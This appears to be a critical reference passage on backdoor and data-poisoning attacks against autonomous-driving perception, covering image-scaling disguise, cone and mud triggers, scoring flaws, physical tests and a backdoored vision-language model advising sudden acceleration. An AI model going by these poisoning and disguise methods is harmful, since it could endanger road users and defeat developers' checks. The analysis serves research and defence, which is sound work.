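Here $\beta_h$ and $\beta_v$ are the factors by which the picture shrinks horizontally and vertically, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_v$ are the width and height of the window in pixels. If $r$ is small, an attacker can control the small picture by changing a few scattered pixels in the large one, which still looks almost the same. If the limit is 1 or more, the software may use every pixel, and the hidden picture tends to be visible in the large one.

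By this formula, the attack looks harder to hide in Han and colleagues' own models than they suggest. TuSimple images are 1280 by 720 pixels.

| Model | Input size | Shrink factor (horizontal, vertical) | Resizing method | Upper limit on $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 512 × 288 | 2.5, 2.5 | OpenCV bicubic | 2.6 |
| LaneATT | 640 × 360 | 2, 2 | OpenCV bicubic | 4 |
| UltraFast | 800 × 288 | 1.6, 2.5 | Pillow bilinear | 4 |
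| PolyLaneNet | 320 × 180 | 4, 4 | OpenCV bicubic | 1 |

None of the four limits is below 1, so the resizing software skips no pixels. Quiring and colleagues also showed altered pictures to 36 people. With OpenCV, the viewers missed most of the hidden pictures once the shrink factor was above 5. With the bilinear and bicubic methods in Pillow, another common image library, they always noticed the hidden picture. Of the 21 open-source lane models that Han and colleagues surveyed, 11 use one of those two Pillow methods.

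Two road scenes look more alike than the unrelated objects in that test, so a hidden bend may be harder to spot. Han and colleagues call their altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no test with human inspectors. They give sizes for only one altered image, and it has PolyLaneNet's shrink factor, which makes hiding easiest of the four. Higher-resolution cameras would make hiding even easier. Shrinking a 4K frame to LaneATT's input size reduces each side sixfold, and OpenCV's bicubic method would then use at most 44% of the pixels.

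The attacker also has to know the resizing method and the input size. Han and colleagues suggest adding a set of images for each common method and expect the mismatched sets to do no harm, but they don't report testing this. Their four models have four different input sizes, so an attacker who didn't know the developer's choice would need four sets. At 100 images each, that is 400 images, or 11% of TuSimple.

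A developer can uncover most of the disguise by looking at the images after shrinking. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, but think developers are unlikely to look because shrinking usually happens inside the training pipeline. Software can also shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare it with the original. Quiring and Rieck found that simple versions of this check missed small hidden triggers. A whole hidden road scene is a much bigger change, and in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report reliable detection when an attack alters the entire picture.

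### Measuring the error as an angle

Instead of relying on attack success rates, Han and colleagues use a rotation angle, which is the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction the model's lines imply:

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_s P_t}}{\lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \rVert \, \lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_t} \rVert}$$

$P_s$ is the car's current position, $P_g$ is the midpoint between the far ends of the lane's two true boundaries, and $P_t$ is the corresponding midpoint for the predicted boundaries.

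Each model was tested on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with the cones added. The table shows average angles in degrees for the images with cones. The poison-annotation column averages five backdoored models of each type, trained with 20 to 100 poisoned images. The untampered figures come from the same experiment.

| Model | Untampered | Poison-annotation | Clean-annotation, left bend read as right | Clean-annotation, right bend read as left |
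|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 23.1 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

The cones barely affect the untampered models, so the backdoor causes nearly all of the error. On clean images, the backdoored models' average angles were within 0.2 degrees of those of the untampered models.

These averages don't show how the errors are spread across the images. An average of 23 degrees could mean a similar error in all 50 images, or errors of 46 degrees in half of them and none in the rest. For the clean-annotation attack, Han and colleagues say only that it worked on "most samples". Their pictured example of the poison-annotation attack has angles of 31 to 39 degrees, well above the averages.

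#### From the image to the road

The angle is measured in the camera image, where perspective distorts distances, so 23 degrees in the picture is a smaller angle on the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a straight, flat road, has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and sees the horizon 420 pixels above the bottom edge of the image. Suppose also that the car's position is the middle of that bottom edge. The same 23 degrees then gives these errors:

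| Distance to the far end of the lane lines | Sideways error there | Angle on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 2.0 m | 8° |
| 30 m | 4.7 m | 9° |
| 70 m | 11.8 m | 10° |

The errors are still large. Even the smallest exceeds the 0.735 metres that Sato and Chen counted as a successful attack. However, they measured how far the car had moved, while these figures measure only where the lines point. A model that made this error in one frame and corrected it in the next might hardly move the car.

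### Accuracy gives a different ranking

In an earlier version of the study, *Clean-Annotation Backdoor Attack against Lane Detection Systems in the Wild*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy instead of angles. Accuracy is the share of predicted points close enough to the true boundary, averaged over all the boundaries in an image. Clean accuracy is almost identical in the two versions, so the figures probably come from the same trained models.

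| Model | Angle, 20 poisoned images | Angle, 100 poisoned images | Accuracy with cones, 20 poisoned images | Accuracy with cones, 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 22.3° | 24.6° | 87.0% | 71.0% |
| LaneATT | 24.6° | 25.4° | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| UltraFast | 15.8° | 20.8° | 71.6% | 67.9% |
| PolyLaneNet | 23.4° | 24.6° | 75.3% | 66.3% |

Untampered models scored between 89.8% and 95.8% on clean images. UltraFast has the smallest angles but loses the most accuracy. The earlier version therefore calls it one of the two most vulnerable models, while the final version describes the attack as less effective on UltraFast than on the other three models.

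This is probably because the angle depends only on where the lines end, while accuracy counts every point along them. With 20 poisoned images, SCNN's lines may already end in the wrong place while most of their length is still correct. The finding that 20 images produce most of the effect is therefore well supported by both measures for LaneATT and UltraFast, but only by angle for SCNN.

The clean-annotation attack shows the same gap between direction and accuracy. On left-hand bends, the cones turned SCNN's predicted direction by 26.8 degrees but reduced its accuracy only from 95.1% to 89.1%. Han and colleagues explain that the predicted line starts to deviate only beyond the cones in this attack, whereas in the poison-annotation attack it does so right in front of the vehicle. A steering system that relies mostly on the nearest stretch of road would therefore react later to the clean-annotation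 attack.

### Where the 96% comes from

The 96% success rate quoted at the start of this reference appears in the introductions of both versions, but neither explains which models or settings it covers. The final version reports all its main results as angles. Its appendix calculates attack success rates, but calls them "very low" and argues that they do not reflect what the attack does.

The difference comes from how each version defines success. The earlier version compares each boundary's accuracy with and without the cones, and counts the attack as successful if the worst-affected boundary loses more than a set share of its accuracy. The appendix to the final version takes all the boundaries into account, although the attack targets only the lane the car is in.

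Suppose an image has four lane boundaries, each detected with 95% accuracy, and the cones reduce accuracy on one of them to 20%. That boundary has lost 79% of its accuracy, but the average loss over all four is 20%. With a 50% threshold, the attack counts as successful if it is measured by the worst boundary but not if it is measured by the average.

Under the worst-boundary rule, the earlier version reports success rates close to 100% for LaneATT and UltraFast at several thresholds, and lower rates for SCNN. The 96% most likely comes from these results and stayed in the introduction when the measure changed. If so, it is the approximate share of test images in which the cones badly displaced at least one line, not the share of cars that would leave their lane.

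### Real cones and two vehicles

Han and colleagues ran physical tests with a Weston unmanned ground vehicle, a small wheeled robot, and a Baidu Apollo development car, each with its own camera. They tested in a car park and on an ordinary road, both on a campus. In the incident they describe, the ground vehicle misread a right turn as a left turn, turned left and hit roadside trees. They show that the attack also worked on the Apollo car but do not describe where that car went.

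The cones were 5 or 7 metres from the camera in the pictured tests. According to the earlier version, 7 metres was chosen because it is the safe braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h). A car at that speed covers 7 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so a driver would have almost no time to react. At motorway speed it would take about a quarter of a second, which may be too short for the steering to move the car far before it passes the cones. These tests therefore provide little evidence about motorway driving.

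On their project page, Han, Xu and colleagues list videos from both sites, with runs using an untampered model and a backdoored one at each. The untampered runs are a useful control because they suggest that the cones alone did not cause the wrong turn. The page also has videos of SCNN models trained with 20 to 100 poisoned images. Neither the page nor the paper gives speeds, the number of runs or success rates.

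The tests show that a model trained on cones pasted into motorway pictures can respond to real cones on a campus road, and that the error can pass through the driving software and turn the wheels. For signs, Gu and colleagues' photograph of a Post-it note supported only the first point.

The videos cannot show how often the attack succeeds. A single successful run is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%, and researchers tend to publish the runs that worked. Han and colleagues also do not say whether a map or another sensor could have overridden the lane model. On a car with either, the same wrong line might have had less effect.

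## Mud and generated cones as lane triggers under changing conditions

Han and colleagues' backdoor responded to two cones in a particular arrangement. From a moving car, the cones change size and angle in every frame, sun or rain changes how they look, and whoever places them may get the position slightly wrong. Two later studies measured how much of the backdoor's effect remains under such changes, and each introduced an attack meant to retain more of it. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* introduced BadLANE, which responds to mud. Liao and colleagues then presented DBALD, which uses an image generator to add cones or mud to the training images, at CVPR 2026.

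Both studies report scores above 90% on TuSimple, and they measure success in nearly the same way. But when the aim is to shift the lane lines sideways, an attack that does nothing still scores about 53% on that dataset, so the published figures need correcting before anyone compares them.

### Four ways to misplace a lane

In both attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to a training picture and rewrites its lane annotation. The BadLANE researchers define four rewrites.

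| Error | What the attacker does to the annotation | Possible effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Deletes every line | Lane keeping has nothing to follow |
| Straightening | Moves the points on a bend onto a straight line fitted to the start of the lane | The car goes straight on at a bend |
| Rotation | Turns each line about its starting point by a fixed angle | The car heads for the next lane or oncoming traffic |
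| Shift | Moves every point sideways by the same number of pixels | The car drives off-centre |

A shift moves each point $p_j$ to $p_j + (\beta, 0)$. Both studies set $\beta$ to 60 pixels, in TuSimple images that are 1,280 pixels wide. All the lines move together, so the centre line moves by the full 60 pixels and the lane keeps its width. A lane-width check would therefore not detect the shift. The size of the shift in metres depends on the distance from the camera.

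Liao and colleagues leave out straightening and test the other three. They rotate the lines by 9 degrees, while BadLANE rotates them by 4.5, so the rotation results are not directly comparable.

### Scoring lane points against the attacker's target

Han and colleagues measured the angle between the right direction and the direction the model gave. The BadLANE researchers argue that this doesn't suit their attacks, because a large angle shows that the model is wrong but not that it is wrong in the way the attacker wanted. They define the attack success rate as

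$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i^{*}}{\sum_i S_i^{*}}$$

where $S_i^{*}$ is the number of lane points in the attacker's version of the annotation for image $i$, and $C_i^{*}$ is the number of those that the model places within 20 pixels of the attacker's position. Clean accuracy is the same calculation with the true annotation.

This rate counts lane points, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that the attack worked on 90% of images. It can also miss real errors. If the model moves a line 30 pixels when the attacker wanted 60, the line is 30 pixels from both the truth and the target, so it counts as neither correct nor a successful attack.

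Sato and Chen's objections to the clean version of the score also apply here. They see no justification for the 20-pixel limit, and they point out that the score treats every line in the picture equally, although an error in the car's own lane matters far more for steering than one in the next lane. Points close to the car should also count for more than distant ones.

### A trigger made of colour

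BadLANE makes a palette from the brown pixels in pictures of mud from the internet and the real world. For each poisoned image, it scatters 900 pixels from this palette in a random irregular shape inside a 100-by-100-pixel square, then puts the square in a random place. Because the shape and position vary, the model learns to respond to a certain amount of brown, which all the poisoned images share.

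Real mud that was not in the training data also activated the backdoor. The researchers pasted 10 pictures of mud, with different shapes and viewing angles, into the test images, and these worked about as well as the scattered pixels. Under changed weather and light, the mud pictures worked slightly better than the pixels on two models, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

A trigger this loose lacks the rarity that Han and colleagues wanted, because mud is common on farm roads and after storms. The researchers also count dirt on the camera lens as a trigger. A splash stays on the lens until someone cleans it, so it could affect every frame of a journey with no attacker nearby.

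Standard test data would probably not reveal a backdoor like BadLANE. Clean accuracy on TuSimple fell by less than a point on three of the four models and by 2.1 points on PolyLaneNet, which suggests that few of those images trigger the backdoor. Liao and colleagues searched clean lane images for natural lookalikes and found 129 with cone-like shapes and none with mud-like textures. A developer who added a few hundred pictures of muddy roads and dirty lenses to the validation set would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching it.

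#### Training for weather and light

The other half of BadLANE prepares the backdoor for conditions that the attacker can't control. The researchers used meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that a model adapts quickly to a new one. Each task starts with a clean road image $x$ and a mud pattern $t_e$ as it would look in some condition, such as strong sun, shadow, rain or snow. A generator learns to produce a pattern $t_m$ that affects an untampered lane model in the same way, by minimising

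$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat f(x+t_m) - \hat f(x+t_e) \rVert_2^2 - \lambda \lVert \hat f(x+t_m) - \hat f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat f$ is the part of the lane model that extracts features. The first term pulls the generated pattern towards mud in that condition, and the second pushes it away from a clean road. Most of the poisoned images carry these generated patterns, and a small number carry scattered brown pixels with simulated weather.

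The researchers also trained versions without these parts. Without the generator, scores fell by 5 to 10 points under changed weather and light. With a moved or reshaped trigger, they hardly changed, and two models did slightly better. A plain brown square in a fixed place scored 71% to 74% when the position, shape, viewpoint or size changed, compared with 81% to 94% for the full attack. So the shapeless pattern mostly helps the attack tolerate movement, and the generator helps it tolerate changes in weather.

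### Moving the trigger and changing the light

In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned 10% of TuSimple's training images and tested the sideways shift. For comparison, they ran a version of Han and colleagues' attack with cones of the same area, always on the middle-left lane. They then changed one thing at a time in the test images. These are the scores for LaneATT, a model that starts from preset lines.

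| Change to the test images | Fixed cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.18% | 94.43% |
| Position | 55.30% | 86.52% |
| Shape | 85.10% | 94.38% |
| Viewpoint | 64.10% | 94.41% |
| Size | 92.73% | 93.00% |
| Sunlight | 51.36% | 92.03% |
| Shadow | 52.41% | 94.07% |
| Rain | 78.55% | 93.78% |
| Snow | 60.29% | 92.42% |

The generated cones work as well as the mud when conditions stay the same. They also remain effective when their size changes, which matters because they appear larger as a car approaches. Moving them or putting them in sunlight nearly halves the score, though at first glance the attack still seems to work about half the time.

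### Why a failed attack scores 53%

The comparison attacks in the same table suggest that a score of 51% or 55% means almost no effect. One attack, based on BadNets, used a white square in the bottom-right corner of the image. On PolyLaneNet, it scored 52.60% on unchanged images and between 52.75% and 52.91% under all eight changes. If the square influenced the model, moving it, resizing it or covering it in snow would probably have changed the score more.

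On RESA, a segmentation model, the white square scored 52.95% when the researchers moved the trigger, exactly the same as an unrelated attack that blends a faint picture into the image. The two scores are unlikely to match to two decimal places unless both attacks have stopped working and the score reflects the model's ordinary output. Liao and colleagues report almost the same number in their TuSimple experiment, where the white square scored 52.98% for a shift on another model, ADNet.

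By the formula above, a model that ignores the trigger should score close to zero. Its lines are in the right place, which is 60 pixels from the attacker's target and three times the permitted distance. *Eigenlanes* (2022), which introduced a lane detector, describes TuSimple's accuracy in the same way, as correct points divided by the number of true lane points. Sato and Chen give a different denominator:

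$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{i \in H} \frac{tp_i}{|H|}$$

$H$ is the set of heights at which the benchmark samples the image, and $tp_i$ is 1 if the predicted and true positions at height $i$ are within 20 pixels of each other. The heights are 10 pixels apart, according to the supplement to *Towards Driving Oriented Metric* (2022).

A lane line doesn't cross every sampled height, because it stops near the horizon, and a line far to one side leaves the picture early. If the scoring also counts a height as correct when neither the model nor the annotation has a line there, every model gets credit for those heights. A sideways shift leaves nearly all of them empty, so a failed attack gets that credit too. The floor would then be roughly the share of sampled heights with no line.

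This explanation is an inference that fits the scores, but neither attack study mentions a floor, and lines that crowd together near the horizon could add a few accidental matches. Scoring an untampered model against the shifted annotations would test the explanation directly, but neither study reports this. *PolyLaneNet* (2020), which introduced the model of that name, calls the TuSimple measure too permissive even for ordinary testing.

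#### Rescaling the scores

A rough correction puts a failed attack at 0% and a fully effective one at 100%:

$$e = \frac{s - f}{c - f}$$

Here $s$ is the reported score, $f$ is the 53% floor, and $c$ is the backdoored model's clean accuracy. The formula uses $c$ because a model that has learned the false lines perfectly should draw them about as accurately as true ones. The rescaled figures below are this reference's inference and do not appear in the study. They use the scores for a moved trigger, which was the hardest change for BadLANE on three of the four models.

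| Model | Fixed cones, reported | Fixed cones, rescaled | BadLANE, reported | BadLANE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 55.30% | 5% | 86.52% | 80% |
| UFLD v2 | 56.82% | 9% | 71.49% | 43% |
| PolyLaneNet | 61.21% | 23% | 78.14% | 70% |
| RESA | 54.75% | 4% | 88.45% | 81% |

On UFLD v2, a row-wise model, BadLANE's reported score falls by about a quarter, from 94.72% to 71.49%, when the trigger moves. After rescaling against the floor, the attack retains 43% of its effect. The exact floor makes little difference, since using 50.83%, the lowest score reported for any attack on this model, gives 46%.

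The correction reduces the cones' apparent effect in sunlight and shadow to essentially zero, since their LaneATT scores there are slightly below 53%. Han and colleagues' cones worked on a real road, but BadLANE tested its own version of the attack and simulated the sunlight by editing images, so the two results don't quite contradict each other. The low scores still suggest that an attacker who trained with one cone position would have to reproduce that position closely.

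Even after rescaling, the 43% is an average over lane points, so it could mean that the whole lane shifts in 43% of images or that some lines shift in every image. Only a shift of the whole lane would put the car off-centre in a predictable share of cases.

### Straightened, rotated and vanished lines

The scores are averages over the same changes of position, shape, viewpoint, size, weather and light. They can't be compared across the four errors because each error has a different floor.

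| Error | Attack | LaneATT | UFLD v2 | PolyLaneNet | RESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening | White square | 93.20% | 93.55% | 86.88% | 94.02% |
| Straightening | Fixed cones | 93.24% | 93.84% | 87.30% | 94.51% |
| Straightening | BadLANE | 93.32% | 94.62% | 86.98% | 94.72% |
| Rotation | White square | 72.28% | 69.43% | 60.23% | 81.94% |
| Rotation | Fixed cones | 77.41% | 78.82% | 66.07% | 83.56% |
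| Rotation | BadLANE | 91.13% | 92.51% | 67.44% | 94.84% |
| Disappearance | White square | 28.23% | 54.99% | 9.21% | 45.78% |
| Disappearance | Fixed cones | 39.73% | 41.01% | 34.40% | 46.78% |
| Disappearance | BadLANE | 96.87% | 91.44% | 93.24% | 96.82% |

All the methods score alike on straightening. Even on PolyLaneNet, where the white square had no visible effect in the shift test, it scores 86.88%, against 86.98% for BadLANE. The researchers suggest that either the target is simple or the model's normal output already overlaps with it. The second seems more likely. They used only pictures with curved lines, but a gentle bend stays within 20 pixels of a straight line for most of its length, so a correct output gets a nearly perfect score.

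The straightening results therefore don't show whether that attack works. Counting only the points where the true and straightened lines are more than 40 pixels apart would fix this, because no prediction could then be within 20 pixels of both.

Rotation has a milder version of the same problem. Turning an upright line by 4.5 degrees moves points within about 250 pixels of the pivot less than 20 pixels sideways, so that part of the line matches the target whether or not the attack works. The BadLANE researchers found that larger angles weakened the attack, and that it did poorly on PolyLaneNet at any angle. They suspect the rotated lines need more complex curves than that model can easily draw.

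BadLANE's clearest result is for the attack that makes lanes disappear, where it scored 91% to 97% across the models. This is a large effect on every model, since the blended picture scored only 5.25% on PolyLaneNet. The formula as written can't produce these scores, because it divides by the number of points in the attacker's annotation, which is zero for this attack, so the researchers must have counted something else.

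### With 1% of the images

The researchers also varied the poisoning rate for the shift attack. At 1%, or about 36 TuSimple images, the average score was 66.8% on PolyLaneNet, 74.1% on LaneATT, 84.7% on UFLD v2 and 88.2% on RESA. These scores are about 37%, 50%, 74% and 81% of the full effect when rescaled with a floor of 53%.

At 5%, all four scores were within 3 points of their values at 10%, and increasing to 20% added less than a point. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that a few dozen images can be enough, although here a few dozen gave a weaker result on two models. A trigger that varies in shape, place and weather may take more examples to learn than a pair of cones that always looks the same.

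### A robot on a miniature road

The physical test was closed-loop and used JetBot, a small open-source robot, on an indoor model road. A backdoored LaneATT model found the lane lines in the robot's camera image, and a simple control program kept the robot midway between them.

The robot drove along a straight stretch at 1 km/h. The researchers tested it on a clean road, with A4-sized mud stickers at random points on the road, and with up to 10% of the camera lens dirtied. They did 20 runs for each combination of condition and camera set-up, 180 in all, and counted the attack as successful whenever the robot left its lane.

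| Camera and light | Clean road | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, 100 lux | 1 of 20 (5%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Camera tilted down 30°, 100 lux | 1 of 20 (5%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Level camera, 1,000 lux | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The robot left its lane on 55 of 60 runs with stickers, 49 of 60 with a dirty lens and 4 of 60 with neither. The clean runs provide a baseline for how often the robot leaves the lane without a trigger. The experiment also counted whole runs, which none of the roadside sign experiments did. Results for the three camera set-ups differed by only one or two runs out of 20, so they show little about the effect of angle or light.

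Some of the 104 departures with mud may be ordinary errors rather than effects of the backdoor. A sheet of A4 is large on a road built for a small robot, and dirt over a tenth of the lens could disturb any lane detector. Sato and Chen's earlier work showed that dirt patterns can fool lane models with no backdoor, although they designed those patterns to do so. An untampered model on the same runs would be needed to show how many of the departures were ordinary errors, but the experiment did not include one.

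Departures in any direction counted, so the test doesn't show that the attacker could choose the error. The conditions were also milder than on a real road. At 1 km/h the robot moves 28 centimetres a second, about the length of one sticker, while a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. The brighter setting, 1,000 lux, is much darker than an overcast day.

### Placing the trigger where the model is most sensitive

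BadLANE puts its mud in random places, and Han and colleagues put their trigger in one fixed spot. Liao and colleagues thought both methods make the trigger less effective than it could be, because many parts of an image have little influence on a model's output. They designed DBALD to choose the spot separately for each training image.

Software first marks the road surface and proposes between 100 and 400 possible positions on it. DBALD then uses a lane model of the same design as the target to measure how sensitive each pixel is:

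$$M(i,j) = \sum_{k} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}} \right|$$

$L$ is the model's error and $x_{i,j,k}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$. When $M$ is large, a small change to that pixel changes the error a lot. For a disappearance attack, $L$ is the part of the error about whether a lane exists, and for a shift or rotation it is the part about the line's position. The chosen position has the highest total.

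An image generator then draws a small cone or patch of mud there. On its own, the generator sometimes bent nearby lane markings or left cars half-drawn, so Liao and colleagues added separate penalties for changing the lane lines and the surroundings. The finished images look natural enough that forensic software missed nearly all of them. Each takes about 6 seconds to generate, so poisoning a tenth of TuSimple would take under 40 minutes.

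Choosing where to place the mud contributes modestly to the effect. On CULane, chosen positions raised the score over random ones by an average of 3.2 points for LaneATT and 6.8 for RESA. An attacker who chooses positions using the wrong model loses most of this benefit but still does slightly better than with random placement. When Liao and colleagues attacked RESA, a shift scored 76.86% with positions chosen using RESA itself, 71.49% with positions chosen using LaneATT, and 69.37% with random positions.

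### Results on city streets and highways

Liao and colleagues compared DBALD, using a mud trigger, with earlier attacks on CULane and TuSimple, poisoning 10% of the images each time. The CULane figures are averages over disappearance, rotation and shift, while the TuSimple figures leave out rotation.

| Model | CULane, fixed cones | CULane, BadLANE | CULane, DBALD | TuSimple, fixed cones | TuSimple, BadLANE | TuSimple, DBALD |
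|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 63.73% | 54.56% | 76.41% | 89.22% | 89.51% | 90.84% |
| ADNet | 63.34% | 54.57% | 66.50% | 59.78% | 63.33% | 80.66% |
| SCNN | 67.07% | 66.39% | 70.74% | 92.76% | 90.38% | 93.54% |
| RESA | 69.07% | 68.85% | 73.39% | 92.29% | 91.83% | 95.43% |

DBALD's reported average improvement is 10.87 points. Against the best earlier attack in each case, the gain averages 5.8 points, mostly from LaneATT on CULane and ADNet on TuSimple. In the other six cases it is between 1 and 4 points, which may be little more than the variation between training runs.

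With LaneATT, BadLANE falls from 89.51% on TuSimple to 54.56% on CULane. Liao and colleagues again attribute the drop to CULane's busier scenes. The 54.56% is probably close to the TuSimple floor only by coincidence, because it is an average of 64.33% for disappearance, 45.22% for rotation and 54.15% for a shift.

The floor for shifts on CULane appears to be much lower. LaneATT scored 32.15% when Liao and colleagues shrank DBALD's mud to 10 by 10 pixels, so the floor for that model can't be much above 32%. BadLANE's 54.15% for a shift would be about 53% of the full effect with a 32% floor and 73% with no floor, so it keeps a good part of its effect on city streets either way. DBALD scored 74.19% for a shift on LaneATT, almost identical to the backdoored model's clean accuracy of 74.20%, which is about what a completely successful attack would score.

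The reason for the lower floor is unclear. Researchers normally score CULane by treating each line as a stripe 30 pixels wide and measuring how much the predicted and true stripes overlap, as *Eigenlanes* describes. Liao and colleagues used the TuSimple point score instead, and their conversion may not have included the empty heights.

The two studies also report different results for BadLANE. The BadLANE study reports the same pattern on CULane as on TuSimple, but in Liao and colleagues' experiment BadLANE did worse than the fixed cones on all four CULane models. Researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, which may explain some of the difference. The cones may also have had an easier test, because Liao and colleagues put them on the adjacent lane near the boundary and do not describe moving them. Moving the cones is what made them ineffective in the BadLANE study.

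#### Night, size and number of images

Mud worked less well at night. For a shift attack on CULane, its score fell 5 to 7 points from normal conditions, depending on the model, while the score for cones fell 2 to 4. Liao and colleagues think cones stand out better in the dark. But much of the drop is probably because the lane models themselves are worse at night. RESA's clean accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 84.77% to 77.37%, while the mud attack lost 4.8 points on the same model.

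The trigger's size affected its score more than lighting did. On LaneATT, a 20-by-20-pixel trigger scored just over 50%, and the score peaked at 74.19% at 40 by 40 pixels. The trigger would therefore probably work only at close range, like a sticker on a sign.

With 1% of the images poisoned, DBALD scored 64.27% on LaneATT and 68.23% on RESA, and from 3% upwards its scores were within about 2 points of its best. Liao and colleagues say that 1% was 177 images, which implies a training set of about 17,700. They give the size as 88,000, so they may have trained on about a fifth of CULane's training images. If so, the 10% attacks altered around 1,770 images instead of 8,800, which is about five times as many as on TuSimple instead of 24 times. The comparison between the two datasets would then be weaker evidence about whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned images.

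### Real cones on closed roads

For the physical test, Liao and colleagues put two types of cone, with different shapes and colours, in various places at four closed-road sites. They took 100 pictures by day and night and ran them through a backdoored LaneATT model trained to shift the lines, with an attack success rate of 57%. When they edited the pictures to add rain, blur or something blocking part of the view, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. On a separate set of 50 pictures of real mud, it was 62%.

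The photographs show full-sized roads, an advance on a robot's miniature road, but the test is open-loop, meaning the model processed the images without steering a vehicle. Liao and colleagues do not report how many separate cone placements the 100 pictures show.

It is also unclear what the 57% measures. It could be 57 of the 100 pictures, judged one at a time, which would give a 95% confidence range of about 47% to 66% even if every picture were an independent test. But by the definition Liao and colleagues give for shift attacks, it should be the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's line, pooled over all the pictures, and its meaning then depends on the floor.

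| What the 57% might be | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Share of pictures | The attack worked on a little over half of them |
| Share of lane points, floor of 53% as on TuSimple | About a tenth of the full effect |
| Share of lane points, floor of 32% or less as on CULane | Between 59% and 77% of the full effect |

The scores with rain and blur, 45% to 49%, are some evidence against the middle row because they would be below that row's floor. They don't rule it out, since bad weather can make a model miss lines entirely and lower its score further. Liao and colleagues describe 57% as lower than in simulation but expected, because they had not retrained the model on pictures from these roads. That may be right, but we can't tell how much lower it is without the floor.

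An untampered LaneATT model would also score above zero on these 100 pictures, because of free heights, chance matches and mistakes caused by the cones, but Liao and colleagues do not report its score. They already have the pictures and the shifted lines, so they could measure it with one run of a clean model. If the clean model scored 50%, the closed-road test would be close to a failure, but if it scored 5%, cones on a real road would have moved more than half of the lane points to where the attacker wanted them.

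## Roadside triggers in driving models that use language

A vision-language model can return a driving decision, rather than a line or label as lane and sign models do. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, attack a system in which the car's software sends the model a camera image and a prompt for driving advice. The model answers in words, for example by advising the car to slow down for a cone, and a conventional planner turns the advice into steering and speed. A backdoored model may still recognise the cone but advise the car to accelerate, so a test of recognition alone would miss the backdoor.

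### How much control the model has

How much harm a false output from the language model can do depends on how the car uses it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a vision-language model that only gives "hints" about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, because it is too slow for real-time control. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a faster component combines camera, lidar and radar data. An independent layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A false hint to accelerate towards a pedestrian would have to get past that layer. A false hint to brake might get through more easily, because stopping hard on a clear road breaks fewer rules.

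Other companies give the model more control. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo, which competes with these companies, told Axios that such systems had not met its safety bar. Vision-language-action models, which process images and text and output movements, are already in cars on sale. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation system in September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

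Developers can also build on a model that another company trained. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) has been on Hugging Face since August, under a licence that allows commercial use. According to NVIDIA, it has 34 billion parameters and uses up to seven cameras to produce a path, a written explanation and a stated action. Nothing suggests that this model has a backdoor. But it can also annotate footage automatically, so a backdoor in a model of this kind might spread to other models through its annotations.

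### Cones, balloons and sudden acceleration

Ni and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the model and has full access to its weights. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, starts from 3,000 front-camera images in nuScenes. Image-editing software adds the trigger object to each picture, and a language model rewrites the original answer so that it recommends the attacker's action. The attacker then trains on these examples alongside the unedited pictures and their original answers, minimising

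$$L = \alpha L_{\text{trigger}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{clean}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's error in reproducing the answers and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sets. The clean pairs teach the model to keep giving normal advice when the object is absent.

The researchers tried five objects, two actions (sudden braking and sudden acceleration) and two general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They tested on another 1,000 nuScenes images. The table gives the attack success rate on edited images and, in brackets, the false activation rate, which is the share of unedited images for which the model recommended the attacker's action.

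| Model and action | Traffic cone | Balloon | Football | Rose | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, brake | 89.3% (3.7%) | 80.4% (0.3%) | 70.5% (1.1%) | 67.6% (1.9%) | 65.3% (0.9%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | 87.6% (1.6%) | 89.5% (1.1%) | 65.2% (0.5%) | 70.1% (1.8%) | 57.8% (2.1%) |
| MiniGPT-4, brake | 74.2% (2.4%) | 71.0% (2.9%) | 67.4% (3.5%) | 57.1% (2.6%) | 65.2% (2.3%) |
| MiniGPT-4, accelerate | 66.8% (0.0%) | 78.7% (0.0%) | 66.4% (0.2%) | 60.7% (0.3%) | 64.7% (0.0%) |

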